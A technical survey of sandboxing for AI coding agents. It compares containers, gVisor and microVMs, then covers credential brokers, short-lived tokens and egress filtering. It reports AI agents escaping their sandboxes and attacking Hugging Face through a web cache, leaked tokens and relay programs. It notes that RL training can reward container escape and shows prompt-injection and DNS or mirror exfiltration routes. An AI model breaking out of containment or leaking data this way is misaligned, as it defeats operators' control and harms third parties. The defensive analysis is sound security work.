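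The host's kernel does all of this work, so the trusted computing base is much the same as Sandlock's, with the software that sets up the container in place of the supervisor. Podala Narasimha (2026) notes in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. Operators can add a system-call filter and a user namespace, which gives the container's administrator account only ordinary rights outside the container. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* warns that user namespaces may make things worse. They let ordinary programs use parts of the kernel otherwise open only to administrators, and those parts have flaws too.

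Programs that share a kernel also share its internal records. The kernel uses locks to stop two programs from changing the same record at once, and Anjali and Swift (2025), in *Locked In, Leaked Out*, traced which locks different workloads had in common. The most common points of interference were the file system's journal, which logs changes before they reach the disk, and the kernel's memory allocator. If the agent's tests create thousands of small files, they may slow down the neighbour's job even though neither program can open the other's files. Measured by shared locks, two programs that compute without making system calls may be perfectly isolated as ordinary processes.

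Companies still run untrusted code in containers on a very large scale. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, describe a service at Amazon that created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for the reinforcement learning of coding agents, in which a model practises software tasks and earns a reward when its code passes the tests. The model's code runs under the administrator account, in containers that share a kernel with other jobs and have no system-call filter. MicroVMs would have required physical servers or nested virtualisation (running virtual machines inside virtual machines), and gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that blocks the sandboxes' outgoing traffic. Yan and colleagues don't claim that the containers protect against a malicious job on the same kernel. Using such containers seems particularly risky for reinforcement learning, because the training can reward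 a model for passing a test by any means, including escaping the container.

### gVisor

gVisor, which Google developed, adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program on the host. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes its two main parts. The Sentry answers the script's system calls, and the Gofer handles files. Each container has its own pair. Google wrote most of the Sentry in Go, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors behind attacks on ordinary kernels.

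The script opens report.py as follows:

1. The script makes the system call. A filter stops the call before the host's kernel carries it out, and the kernel sends a signal to the script's process.
2. A small routine that gVisor has installed in the process receives the signal and writes the request into memory that it shares with the Sentry.
3. The Sentry handles the request as a kernel would. Because report.py is on the host, it forwards the request to the Gofer.
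4. The Gofer, which runs outside the sandbox, checks the request and opens the file.
5. When the script reads from the file, the Sentry can get the contents from the host without going through the Gofer again.

The first two steps describe Systrap, the interception method that *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) introduced. Systrap can also replace a system call's instructions with a direct jump to gVisor's own code, which avoids the slow signal the next time. The last two steps follow Google Cloud's account. Google designed the Gofer for remote file systems, and in 2023 the gVisor project acknowledged that it brought few advantages and a lot of overhead for local files.

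A request for the customer database fails at the Gofer, which can reach only the files the operator has given this container. If the script exploits a flaw in the Sentry, it gains control of an ordinary process with its own system-call filters, as Bogomolov points out. The attacker then usually needs a second flaw, in the host's kernel. However, the Sentry makes its own requests to that kernel for memory, files and network traffic. A kernel flaw that the script can trigger through these requests could be enough by itself, so the host's kernel remains in the trusted computing base along with the Sentry and the Gofer.

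To build gVisor, Google also had to rewrite a large part of Linux. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes that gVisor supports fewer programs than Docker, the widely used container software, because it doesn't implement some system calls. A coding agent's build tool might therefore fail in the sandbox even though it works on the developer's own machine.

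### A microVM

In a microVM, the script's request goes to the microVM's own complete Linux kernel. With Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services uses for Lambda, this guest kernel finds report.py on a virtual disk. If the contents aren't already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel requests the blocks it needs from the disk. Firecracker emulates the disk and reads the blocks from an image file on the host. The host's kernel therefore never handles the script's system call or the name report.py. The customer database isn't on the virtual disk, so even an agent that takes over the guest kernel won't find it there.

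Kata Containers runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine and works with a company's existing container tools. On Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers on a cluster, administrators can set each workload to use Kata or gVisor.

The trusted computing base includes the processor's virtualisation features, the hypervisor, the host's kernel (which often contains the hypervisor) and the program that emulates devices. It doesn't include the guest kernel, so an attacker who uses one of Linux's many flaws to take over that kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor's interface or in an emulated device to escape. Researchers do find such flaws, but Firecracker emulates only a few simple devices in which they could occur. Anjali and Swift class a Firecracker guest's kernel, memory allocation and file system as isolated from those of its neighbours. The hardware is shared,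 as in the other designs.

### What each design costs

The available measurements give only a rough ranking, because they come from different machines and many were made by developers of one of the products. Wang and Zheng compared Sandlock with Docker on one computer, partly using Redis, an in-memory database that makes many small system calls. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), by the makers of Edera, a competing product, timed the startup of four other systems. In 2021 the Chinese company Ant reported its overhead per system call on the gVisor website. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reported on nine agents running in gVisor at a healthcare technology company. The row for Firecracker's specification gives the figures that Docker quotes.

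| Design | Measurement | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Running a trivial command | About 6 ms, of which Sandlock adds 5 ms | Wang and Zheng: six-core AMD Ryzen 5, 8 GB of memory, Linux 6.18, median of 20 runs |
| Docker | Running a trivial command | About 44 times as long as Sandlock | Same computer |
| Sandlock | Redis writes per second | 75,200, compared with 75,500 without a sandbox | Same computer: 50 clients, 256-byte values, median of 5 runs |
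| Docker | Redis throughput | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox | Same test |
| gVisor | Intercepting one system call | About 800 ns; an ordinary call takes 70 ns | gVisor: Ant's systems, 2021 |
| gVisor | Opening a network connection | 2–5 ms extra | Maiti: production agents on Kubernetes |
| gVisor | Reading files in sequence | 20–40% overhead | Same agents |
| Docker | Startup | 0.57 s | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
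| gVisor | Startup | 0.68 s | Same study |
| Kata Containers | Startup | 1.9 s | Same study, with hardware virtualisation |
| Firecracker | Startup | 2.4 s | Same study, with hardware virtualisation |
| Firecracker | Boot time and memory overhead per machine | 125 ms and under 5 MB | Specification, as Docker quotes it |

The two startup times for Firecracker differ by a factor of about 19. The specification probably counts only the boot of a minimal machine, while the study timed a more complete start. *Tracekit Box*, which gives each job its own Firecracker machine, reports boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. The 5 MB covers only the overhead of running the machine, and the guest's kernel and programs need additional memory.

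gVisor's cost depends almost entirely on what the program does. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, it adds nothing to the cost of ordinary calculations or raw memory access, because the processor runs the program's instructions directly. A program that makes 1,000 system calls a second would lose less than a thousandth of its time at Ant's 800 nanoseconds per call. At 100,000 calls a second, it would lose 80 milliseconds of every second. Small Redis operations suffer most because each does very little work between calls. Edera cites a 2019 study in which gVisor's system calls took 2 to 11 times as long as normal, but this was before Systrap.

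Sandlock has a similar weak point. It adds almost no overhead when the kernel can apply its rules by itself, but if the supervisor has to check each network message, the round trip for a small message rises from 20 to 55 microseconds. Wang and Zheng consider this irrelevant for calls to a language model, which take from a tenth of a second to several seconds.

The choice of sandbox often accounts for little of the startup delay. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container that needed three common Python packages, with nothing stored on the machine beforehand and a connection of one gigabit per second. It took 17.4 seconds to become ready, of which downloading and unpacking the packages took 15.0 seconds, and starting the container and loading them took 2.1. Replacing this container with a microVM might add a second or two. In the traces that Yan and colleagues sampled,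 sandboxes also sat idle for 74–91% of their lifetime, waiting for the model to produce its next action.

Startup delays add up if every command gets its own sandbox. Wang and Zheng note that an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. *Goldilocks Isolation* measured a delay of 2.4 seconds for Firecracker, so thirty commands would add 72 seconds of waiting, compared with 0.15 seconds with Sandlock. An operator who wants a microVM can avoid most of this delay by starting the machine in advance or using one machine for the whole task.

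### Openings in a strong boundary

Operators often have to make openings in a sandbox so that an agent can do useful work, commonly to let it use a GPU. A program that uses a GPU sends requests to the GPU's driver, a large piece of software that usually runs with the kernel's full rights. *Steerability via constraints* (2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents, gives the agent direct access to a laptop's graphics card because the card can't be divided between users. It accepts that the sandbox would not contain an attacker who compromises the driver. gVisor can relay requests to Nvidia's driver, but the paper calls this support experimental and notes that it lags behind new driver versions.

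Shared folders also give an agent access to files outside the virtual machine. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers. SideKernel automatically shares the folder in which the user starts it, so the agent can read, change or delete everything there. If the folder contains the configuration file with the cloud token, the agent can read the token. The agent could also change a build script that the developer later runs outside the sandbox, where it would have the developer's full rights. Firecracker has no device for sharing folders, so operators have to copy files in and out. This is slower, but it gives them an obvious point at which to inspect the changes.

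Sandboxes can leak information to each other through shared files, even if they can only read them. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* points out that gVisor checks system calls but doesn't necessarily make a private copy of each file. Two sandboxes that read the same file may therefore use the same copy in the host's memory. The speed of a read can then reveal whether somebody else has used the file recently.

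Coding agents often use Docker to build and test software. The easiest way to allow this is to give the agent's container access to the control socket of the host's Docker service, the connection programs use to send it commands. This service normally has administrator rights on the host and will start containers with whatever settings the caller requests, so the agent can take control of the host without breaking out of its own container. Docker advises that containers can't safely isolate a program that needs its own Docker service. Its product for coding agents, Docker Sandboxes, puts a separate Docker service inside each microVM.

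The opposite mistake is to let outsiders run commands in the sandbox. In an earlier version of Sandman, the program that received commands in each sandbox didn't check who had sent them. During a test, an unrelated job on the same cluster ran commands in sandboxes whose outgoing traffic was blocked. Such a job could have changed the files used to grade a model, and so changed the model's reward. Sandman now requires a separate token for each sandbox, and network rules limit who can connect. The rules for incoming and outgoing traffic together raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

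Persistent sessions weaken the boundary between tasks. Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session, because one that lasts across several users can carry contamination between them. Yan and colleagues found that the usual commands for resetting a code repository don't restore the rest of a used sandbox. When Sandman reuses a grading sandbox, it also checks installed packages, home directories, running processes and other things that earlier jobs had changed. It reuses a sandbox at most eight times, and because it checks only the items on its list, it can miss other changes.

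Readie starts clean sandboxes quickly. It stores snapshots of container memory with popular packages already loaded, starts each job from one of them, and destroys the container afterward. In Sivaraman and colleagues' tests, a container with one of three common packages was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Agents may still need a sandbox that keeps its state between commands within a task. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that the researchers studied, the agent started using new packages after its first step, so it would lose time if it had to reinstall them for every command.

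### How many people use a sandbox

Many users of coding agents have no sandbox. Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of these 68, 26 (38.2%) ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 (51.5%) had never used one. Among those who didn't use a sandbox, 60% had never considered it and 25.7% thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

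The 33 current and former users had mostly practical complaints. Eight had trouble with networking, such as reaching a test website inside the sandbox from their own browser. Eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

Prasakis recruited respondents from his professional network, a startup community in Zurich and forums at Georgia Tech, and treats the results as anecdotal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandboxes may be even less common among ordinary users.

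SideKernel tries to remove the practical obstacles by automatically sharing the current folder, copying the user's agent settings into the virtual machine and making the sandbox's network ports available on the host computer. Some of this convenience reduces security, since a malicious agent could use an open port to offer a harmful service to the host. SideKernel passed 19 of Prasakis's 23 tests for useful features, the same number as Docker Sandboxes, while three smaller products passed 12 each. Prasakis designed the tests and ran them on his own product. They also check only whether a feature exists, so they are weak evidence of how well a sandbox resists an attack.

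Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build all have built-in sandboxes. Prasakis groups these with sandboxes that rely on the operating system or a language runtime, rather than those that use virtual machines. A built-in sandbox must be on by default to protect people who have never considered using one. A modest sandbox that starts automatically would probably protect them better than a microVM they have to find and install.

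### MicroVMs or lighter sandboxes

Abhishek Bhardwaj, an engineer at OpenAI, argued for microVMs in a July 2026 talk reported by the technology news site The Stack. A capable model might exploit a kernel flaw because somebody attacks the model or because it pursues a task too aggressively. Bhardwaj said that escaping a microVM requires a much harder series of exploits than escaping a container or gVisor, but he didn't claim that escape is impossible.

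This argument gets stronger as models improve. iximiuz Labs considers agents already very good at finding ways to gain more privileges by chaining several vulnerabilities.

Virtual machines are also more common than they once were. Amazon runs its customers' code in Firecracker, and E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, also uses it. Firecracker doesn't run on macOS or Windows, so Docker wrote its own software for running virtual machines on developers' laptops, according to its *Why MicroVMs*. That software is part of the trusted computing base, and outsiders have had less time to find its flaws. Anthropic's experience suggests that this matters, because the established hypervisors held up and a newly written proxy failed.

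The case for lighter sandboxes rests on how isolation has failed in practice. A microVM doesn't help if the operator puts a cloud token inside it or connects it to a faulty outside service. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got out through a proxy they were allowed to use for downloading software packages. According to OpenAI, the sandbox design wasn't the problem. A company with a limited budget may therefore gain more from removing credentials and checking its network rules than from moving its containers into virtual machines.

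Lighter sandboxes can also match permissions more closely to each step of a task. Installing packages requires a network connection, but running the tests afterwards often doesn't, so Sandlock can withdraw network access when the tests begin. It can also run two steps with different permissions. For example, one step can read a customer table without network access, while another has network access but can't open the table. The first step may still pass customer data to the second, so the developer has to decide what may go between them. A single microVM for the whole task would normally give both steps the same access.

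These advantages matter most on a developer's own computer, where no other tenant's job is at risk and a slow or awkward sandbox is likely to be switched off. On the rented server, however, the neighbour never agreed to trust the company's agent, and Wang and Zheng themselves recommend a microVM when hostile tenants share a machine. The company could also combine the two designs by running each task in its own microVM and using a system-call filter and Landlock inside it to restrict individual commands. An agent that exploited a flaw in the guest kernel could bypass the inner rules, but it would still be inside the virtual machine.

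## Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Even the strongest virtual machine can't protect a cloud token that the operator has put inside it. The operator can instead keep the token outside the sandbox and have a program there use it on the agent's behalf.

### Where an agent finds credentials

Programs often receive credentials as environment variables, named values that a process normally passes on to the processes it starts. Developers keep other credentials in configuration files, such as the home directory files that hold cloud passwords and the SSH keys used to log in to other machines. A shell usually saves the commands a developer types, so a token pasted into a command months ago may still be in the history file. Repositories keep a history too, so deleting a password from a file doesn't delete it from earlier versions.

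Some credentials come over the network rather than from the disk. Cloud providers run a metadata service, which a virtual machine reaches at a fixed network address. If the company has assigned a role to the machine, the service provides temporary credentials for that role, often to any program that can reach the address.

Sockets that connect to other local programs, such as Docker's control socket and the ssh-agent socket, are easy to overlook. The ssh-agent program keeps a developer's SSH keys in memory and signs login requests with them, so code in a sandbox with access to its socket can log in as the developer without reading the keys.

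Turning on a sandbox doesn't necessarily protect credentials. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default read almost the whole computer, including the folders that usually hold Amazon cloud credentials and SSH keys. They also inherit the environment variables of the program that started them.

Telling an agent to leave credentials alone isn't enough to protect them. *Steerability via constraints* cites three papers from 2026 for its claim that defences in the prompt don't stop the theft of secrets once an agent has a command line. An agent can also leak a token by accident, for example by listing environment variables while debugging a failing test.

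McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, distinguishes between keeping credentials out of the text sent to the model's provider and keeping them out of the agent's environment altogether. A filter that removes access tokens from command output might achieve the first, but the agent's commands could still use them.

### A request through a credential broker

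A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that holds a credential and uses it for the program inside. *Tracekit Box* builds one into the proxy that carries all of a job's network traffic. The job's microVM has no network card, so its traffic can't take another route. Suppose the coding agent needs to read a bug report on GitHub, the code-hosting site:

1. On the host, the operator gives Tracekit Box the GitHub token and binds it to an exact host name and to one header, a labelled line at the top of a web request. The default is the Authorization header.
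2. Tracekit Box copies the repository into the microVM, leaving out its version history and common types of credential file. It refuses to start if it finds the token in any remaining file, environment variable or command.
3. Inside the microVM, the variable that would normally hold the token contains a placeholder, a label followed by 32 hexadecimal digits.
4. The agent's ordinary GitHub tool puts the placeholder in the Authorization header and sends the request, which goes to the proxy on the host.
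5. The proxy looks up GitHub's network address itself. It refuses private addresses and those of metadata services, whatever the operator's list of permitted sites contains. A separate program, which the agent can't reach, then decides whether to allow the connection and signs a record of the decision.
6. The proxy has to decrypt the request to change it. It uses a certificate authority created for this job, whose certificates are valid only for the bound hosts. It then opens its own encrypted connection to GitHub and checks GitHub's certificate.
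7. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token, records the use and forwards the request.
8. When the reply arrives, the proxy searches it for the token, including several encoded forms, and blanks out any copies.

Without the last step, an agent could obtain the token from services that repeat parts of a request in their replies.

If the agent puts the placeholder in a different header, the proxy blocks the request. It also blocks placeholders sent to other sites if it can read the traffic. By default, it doesn't decrypt connections to sites without a bound credential, so a placeholder could be sent over one of these connections, but it would be useless to the recipient.

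Some brokers don't use placeholders. In Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), the agent sends a request without credentials and a program outside the sandbox adds them. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy that overwrites the authentication header. Overwriting also helps against attackers who give the agent a key to their own account. An agent usually needs to reach its model provider, so an attacker with an account there could have the agent upload stolen files to that account through a permitted address. Willison (2026) mentions theft through the file service of Anthropic's API as one of the risks the company had missed. If the proxy overwrites the attacker's key, the upload goes to the customer's account instead.

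### What the tests of Tracekit Box covered

Tracekit Box passed all 13 end-to-end checks on real hardware. In one, a test server received the real credential in the Authorization header while the microVM held only the placeholder. In another, the proxy blocked the same placeholder when it appeared in a different header. A third confirmed that a request to the metadata service failed. The checks were scripted, and each covered one typical case.

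Fuzzing, which feeds a program many odd or malformed inputs, revealed more. Fifteen fuzzing tests found nine faults, six of them in the proxy, and the developer has fixed all nine. The most serious let an unusual form of request get past the destination check. The proxy would attach the real token and send the request to the permitted site, but the request would name another site as its destination. Some servers might have forwarded the token to that other site, while the signed record named only the permitted one. Another fault let certain replies reach the microVM without being searched.

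*Tracekit Box* lists several limitations. Nobody has yet tested the system with a capable agent instructed to escape, or measured how much the proxy slows down requests. Firecracker runs without its jailer, which would further restrict the virtual machine's process on the host. Any program running under the same user account as the host software can approve connections. The tests are therefore good evidence that the broker works as designed, but weak evidence that it would withstand a determined agent.

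### Claude Code and OpenShell

*Tracekit Box* claims that, as far as its author knows, none of the agent sandboxes it compares keeps credentials out while letting the agent use them. The comparison includes sandbox-runtime, Anthropic's open-source version of Claude Code's sandbox, and OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source sandbox for agents. However, both companies' documentation describes this feature.

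Claude Code can protect a credential in two ways, according to Anthropic. In "deny" mode, it hides the file or environment variable from sandboxed commands. In "mask" mode, the commands receive a placeholder, and a proxy inserts the real value into requests to hosts the user has named. Varlock, which makes its own credential proxy, lists masking as a feature of sandbox-runtime as well.

The main weakness is that Claude Code protects only the credentials someone lists, and the list is empty by default. Masking also requires letting the proxy decrypt traffic, a setting Anthropic calls experimental. On macOS a masked file becomes unreadable, so a tool that needs the file may fail. Claude Code ignores mask entries in a project's own settings, because otherwise a downloaded repository could name an attacker's server as a destination for the developer's token.

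For some services, replacing a placeholder with the real key isn't enough. Requests to Amazon's cloud don't contain the secret key, only a signature computed from it, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. Claude Code's proxy can re-sign these requests with the real key. By default, it rejects any types of signed request it can't re-sign.

OpenShell uses placeholders without a separate list. NVIDIA's *Providers* explains that the operator attaches credentials when creating the sandbox and can't add more while it runs. NVIDIA notes elsewhere that this stops the agent's access from growing during a session. The proxy accepts placeholders in headers, URL paths and query parameters. If it finds a placeholder it can't match to a credential, it rejects the request.

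These additional locations let OpenShell work with more services. The messaging service Telegram, for example, takes a bot's token in the web address. NVIDIA's *Credential Storage* covers NemoClaw, a tool that sets up agents in OpenShell. NVIDIA has also added substitution in the request body for one search service that takes its key there. NemoClaw won't report the sandbox as ready if the real search key is visible inside it.

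The additional locations also carry some risk, because servers often log web addresses and services may repeat them in error messages. *Providers* states that OpenShell doesn't change replies, so an agent could read a credential that a service sent back. Tracekit Box is stricter on both points, but it doesn't work for programs that need to put their key anywhere except one header.

The claim in *Tracekit Box* is therefore wrong about OpenShell, and right about Anthropic's sandbox unless someone has turned masking on. Anthropic went further in its cloud service, Claude Code on the web, where git credentials and signing keys never enter the sandbox, according to *Beyond permission prompts*.

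Placeholders are also useful when other limits fail. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a fault in early versions of sandbox-runtime, which didn't properly enforce network limits if the user had listed no permitted sites. A user who wanted to block everything could have ended up with an agent that had internet access. Version 0.0.16 fixed this. If the sandbox held a placeholder instead of a real token, such a fault could not have exposed the token.

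### Narrow and short-lived tokens

A token's scope is the set of actions it permits, and its lifetime is how long services accept it. The cloud token on the rented server has the widest possible scope because it controls the company's whole account. Suppose it never expires, and an attacker copies it at six on Friday evening. The company notices at nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later.

Suppose instead that the company had issued a 15-minute token for reading and changing one repository, and the attacker copied it five minutes later.

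| | Standing administrator token | 15-minute token for one repository |
|---|---|---|
| Time available to the attacker | 63 hours | 10 minutes |
| Data the attacker can read | Customer database, backups and everything else in the account | Source code of the sales report |
| Changes the attacker can make | Delete backups, create accounts, rent servers at the company's expense | Change or delete code in one repository |
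| What may remain afterwards | New accounts and servers under the attacker's control | Malicious code that somebody later runs |
| What the company has to check | The whole cloud account | Ten minutes of activity in one repository |

Most of the difference comes from the token's narrower scope. A program can copy a small repository in seconds, so a ten-minute lifetime still leaves enough time to steal the code. The short lifetime helps more when someone finds a token later, for example in an old log or backup.

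Short-lived tokens help less if the attacker controls the agent. A 15-minute token expires long before a three-hour task is finished, so a broker will usually renew it. NVIDIA's *Providers v2* describes a design in which each credential's profile covers renewal, along with the servers and programs the credential is for. An attacker who injects an instruction can then use the agent's access for all three hours, even though each token expires on time. But renewal doesn't widen the token's scope, so the agent still can't reach a customer database that the token didn't already cover.

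### Identity for workloads and sessions

A program has to prove its identity before it gets a short-lived token. If it does so with a stored password, an attacker can steal the password instead. Workload identity removes the need for a stored password. The platform that starts the program can already identify it and its owner, so it signs a short statement identifying both. The cloud provider checks the signature and returns a temporary token with the rights the company assigned to that program. McKerchar recommends workload identity where services support it, particularly for access to the model provider, because it keeps long-lived credentials out of model contexts and logs.

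All the code in a workload normally shares the workload's identity, so if the agent's sandbox can present the signed statement, a malicious package that the agent installs there can too. A company that uses a broker should therefore give the workload identity to the broker and keep the statement out of the sandbox.

Giving each agent session its own identity limits the damage further. If all of a company's agents share one account, the company may be unable to tell from the logs which session deleted a file, and revoking the account's access stops every agent. A shared credential for a package service contributed to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

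21st.dev's *Security & limits* describes a service that gives each sandbox a signed token naming the user, the team and the credential stores available to that run. The agent can read this token but can't forge one for another user, because the signing key stays outside the sandbox. The token expires before the sandbox can expire. Anyone who stole it could use it only at the service's proxy and for the stores it names.

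### Misusing a credential without reading it

A broker can keep an agent from reading a credential, but the agent can still misuse the access that the credential gives it. Suppose a stranger files a bug report containing instructions for the agent to copy a confidential file from the company's private code into a public comment. The agent sends the comment to GitHub with the right placeholder in the right header, so the request passes all the broker's checks and the broker adds the real token. Anthropic warns in its advice on deploying agents that if an agent has permissive credentials for an allowed site, the operator has to make sure the agent can't use that site to send data out.

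This is a form of the confused deputy problem, which the computer scientist Norm Hardy named in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a protected folder, which also held the billing records. A user who couldn't write to those records entered the name of the billing records as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite them. Similarly, the broker uses the company's authority to carry out a stranger's instruction, and nothing in the request shows where the instruction came from.

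One defense is to permit particular actions rather than a whole site. McKerchar calls the strict version a sealed tool. The agent picks an action from a fixed list, such as "read bug report", and supplies a number. The broker builds the request itself, so the agent can't change the address or the headers. If the list doesn't include public comments, the attack in the example fails.

McKerchar found no project that provided this in full. The agent also can no longer use any function that nobody has defined for it. He suggests starting with the three to five most sensitive services and using ordinary brokers for the rest. If the agent needs to write public comments, a sealed tool can't distinguish a harmless comment from a leak. The information-flow labels in FIDES and CaMeL could help because they record where a comment's text came from.

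Another option is to require a person's approval before the broker uses the credential. McKerchar wants each approval tied to a single request, so that the agent can't fake or reuse it. In one existing standard, the person approves on their own device and the broker receives a short-lived token for that transaction only. A broker could also keep the credential encrypted with a key that it can recover only when the person confirms, for example with a fingerprint.

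None of this makes people read the requests more carefully. McKerchar would therefore approve safe, frequent actions automatically and ask only about rare, irreversible ones. That policy seems reasonable for preventing database deletions but less so for preventing leaks, because a comment that leaks data can look like dozens of routine ones.

### The broker as a target

A broker collects valuable credentials in one place and has to process whatever the agent sends it. NVIDIA calls the OpenShell gateway "the only system of record for stored credentials". Having a single store leaves fewer copies to protect, but an attacker who took over the gateway could use every credential it held. The broker is part of the trusted computing base, and its code is hard to get right, as the faults that fuzzing found in Tracekit Box's proxy show.

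Companies can limit the damage by running separate brokers. In the running example, one might hold only the GitHub token and another only a read-only login for the customer database. They would have to run as separate processes under different accounts, or preferably on different machines. Tracekit Box gives each job its own proxy, but a single program on the host runs them all, so a flaw that gave an attacker control of that program would expose every job's credentials. Separate brokers take more work, because somebody has to configure, update and monitor each one.

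A broker can also use workload identity to fetch a 15-minute token when a request arrives, so that a stolen backup of its disk contains no long-lived credentials. A key service can refuse to release a key to a machine that hasn't proved which software it runs. An attacker who controls the running broker can still request new tokens until someone notices. NVIDIA advises creating a dedicated key with few rights for search, and doing the same here would limit the attacker to those rights.

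## Network access and shared services

A broker can keep the company's cloud token out of the sandbox, but the coding agent could still send any source code or customer records it has read to any computer it can reach. Egress control reduces this risk by limiting the sandbox's outgoing network traffic. It also limits the harm from an agent that has broken out of its sandbox, because the agent still needs a network route to attack other machines.

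### Filtering outgoing traffic

Operators usually start by setting a firewall, which checks network traffic against a list of rules, to drop every outgoing connection that no rule permits. A list of forbidden sites would not block a site that an attacker had just registered.

The operator then adds the destinations the task requires. For the sales report, these might be the company's code repository and a source of software packages. A simple firewall identifies destinations by network address and port, which makes the list hard to maintain. Large hosting companies serve thousands of unrelated websites from the same addresses, and a site's address can change without notice.

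A filtering proxy avoids this problem by filtering on domain names. The firewall lets the sandbox connect only to the proxy, and the agent's tools send it requests for sites by name, such as github.com. The proxy checks each name against its list and, if the name is allowed, connects to the site itself. If it also decrypts the traffic, it can enforce finer rules, such as allowing downloads from one repository and blocking uploads. Without decryption, it can read little more than the site's name and the amount of data.

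In *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026), Red Hat compared such a proxy with a virtual machine. Its engineers ran the same coding agent in a Kata virtual machine, in NVIDIA's OpenShell with a proxy that allowed connections only to the model's inference server, and in both together. To simulate a successful prompt injection, they themselves ran a command to send the agent's environment variables to another server on the cluster. The virtual machine alone let the data out because it doesn't inspect network traffic. The proxy blocked the transfer in the other two setups.

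A second attack, which exploited a flaw in the Linux kernel, had the opposite result. The virtual machine contained it, but OpenShell alone did not. Red Hat sells the virtual machine product. Red Hat's network test covered a single attempt to reach a forbidden address, and its engineers didn't try to send the data out through the permitted inference server.

Name lookups need their own control. To connect to a website by name, a program first gets the site's network address from a resolver, a Domain Name System (DNS) server. If the resolver doesn't have the address stored, it queries the server responsible for that name, which the name's owner controls. A lookup for an invented name under an attacker's domain therefore reaches the attacker, even if the firewall blocks every direct connection to the attacker's computers.

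Both the invented name in a DNS lookup and the reply can contain data. A name can be up to 253 characters long, so a program that fits 150 characters of data into each lookup could send a 15-kilobyte customer list in 100 lookups. The operator can prevent this by giving the sandbox no resolver and having the proxy look up the names on its list. If programs in the sandbox need a resolver, it should answer only for listed names and forward no other lookups.

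If all these filters run on the host, an agent that takes over the host can rewrite them. Operators therefore add a second filter elsewhere, such as on the cluster's network gateway, and keep the means of changing it off the host. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the company's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through a service those controls allowed it to use.

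### What a permitted destination can carry

A destination list limits which computers the agent can contact but does much less to limit what it sends them, as in the earlier example of a confidential file copied into a public GitHub comment. Blocking uploads doesn't fully solve this, because the agent can still put confidential data in the address of a page it requests, and the site may log or display that address.

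A permitted site may also run programs that its users upload. On 26 May 2026, OpenAI's agents had access to a web cache, a service that let research jobs read internet content under central controls. The agents found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally published. They used the tokens to write to Hugging Face through the cache, then set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's application hosting service that fetched other web pages for them. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this episode to the July attack.

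The same problem affects filters at the company being attacked. During the July attack, agents put commands for the Hugging Face servers they had taken over in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, and the servers uploaded the results there. A filter that trusted the site would have allowed all of this traffic.

Operators can reduce these leaks by allowing access to one repository instead of a whole site, or by refusing every request that changes something. A local copy of the material the agent needs is safer, as long as the server holding the copy has no route to the outside.

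### A closed sandbox two steps from the internet

Companies often run a package mirror, a server on their own network that keeps copies of public software packages. If an agent requests a package that the mirror lacks, the mirror usually downloads it from the internet. Suppose the firewall permits only three connections:

- agent's sandbox → package mirror
- second sandbox → package mirror
- package mirror → internet

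Finding everything the agent might reach requires following connections outward from its sandbox. The sandbox can connect to the mirror, and the mirror can connect to the internet. The sandbox is therefore two steps from the internet, but it would look closed to someone who checked only its own connections.

The second step requires the mirror to do something its operator didn't intend. A mirror that works properly fetches packages from fixed sources. However, some services have a weakness called server-side request forgery, which lets a caller make the service send requests to addresses the caller chooses. An agent might also take over the mirror completely and use all of its connections, which is the worst case shown in the graph.

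The mirror also links the two sandboxes. They cannot connect to each other directly, but the agent in one can leave data on the mirror for the agent in the other to collect. The table shows what remains possible after various changes, assuming the agent controls any mirror it can reach.

| Change | Route to the internet | Route to the second sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| None | Through the mirror | Through the mirror |
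| The firewall lets the mirror reach only one public package registry | Through the registry | Through the mirror |
| Staff copy in approved packages, and the mirror has no internet connection | None | Through the mirror |
| Each sandbox has its own mirror without an internet connection | None | None |

The second row helps less than it appears to, because public registries generally accept packages from anyone with an account. The table omits making the mirror read-only because an agent that controlled the mirror could ignore that setting. The setting is still worth using, since it prevents agents from leaving messages as long as the mirror's software works.

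The last row gives the strongest separation but requires the most work, because staff have to supply every new package to every mirror. Real networks also contain servers for logs, passwords and monitoring, each with its own connections, so the operator has to do the same for each.

### The package service at OpenAI

Before July 2026, OpenAI's research environment resembled the first row of the table. Each training or evaluation run had its own container, with a command line, a browser and the ability to install packages. The company controlled network access separately. Some runs had no internet access, while others could read web pages through the cache. Packages came through Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog that OpenAI hosted on its own network.

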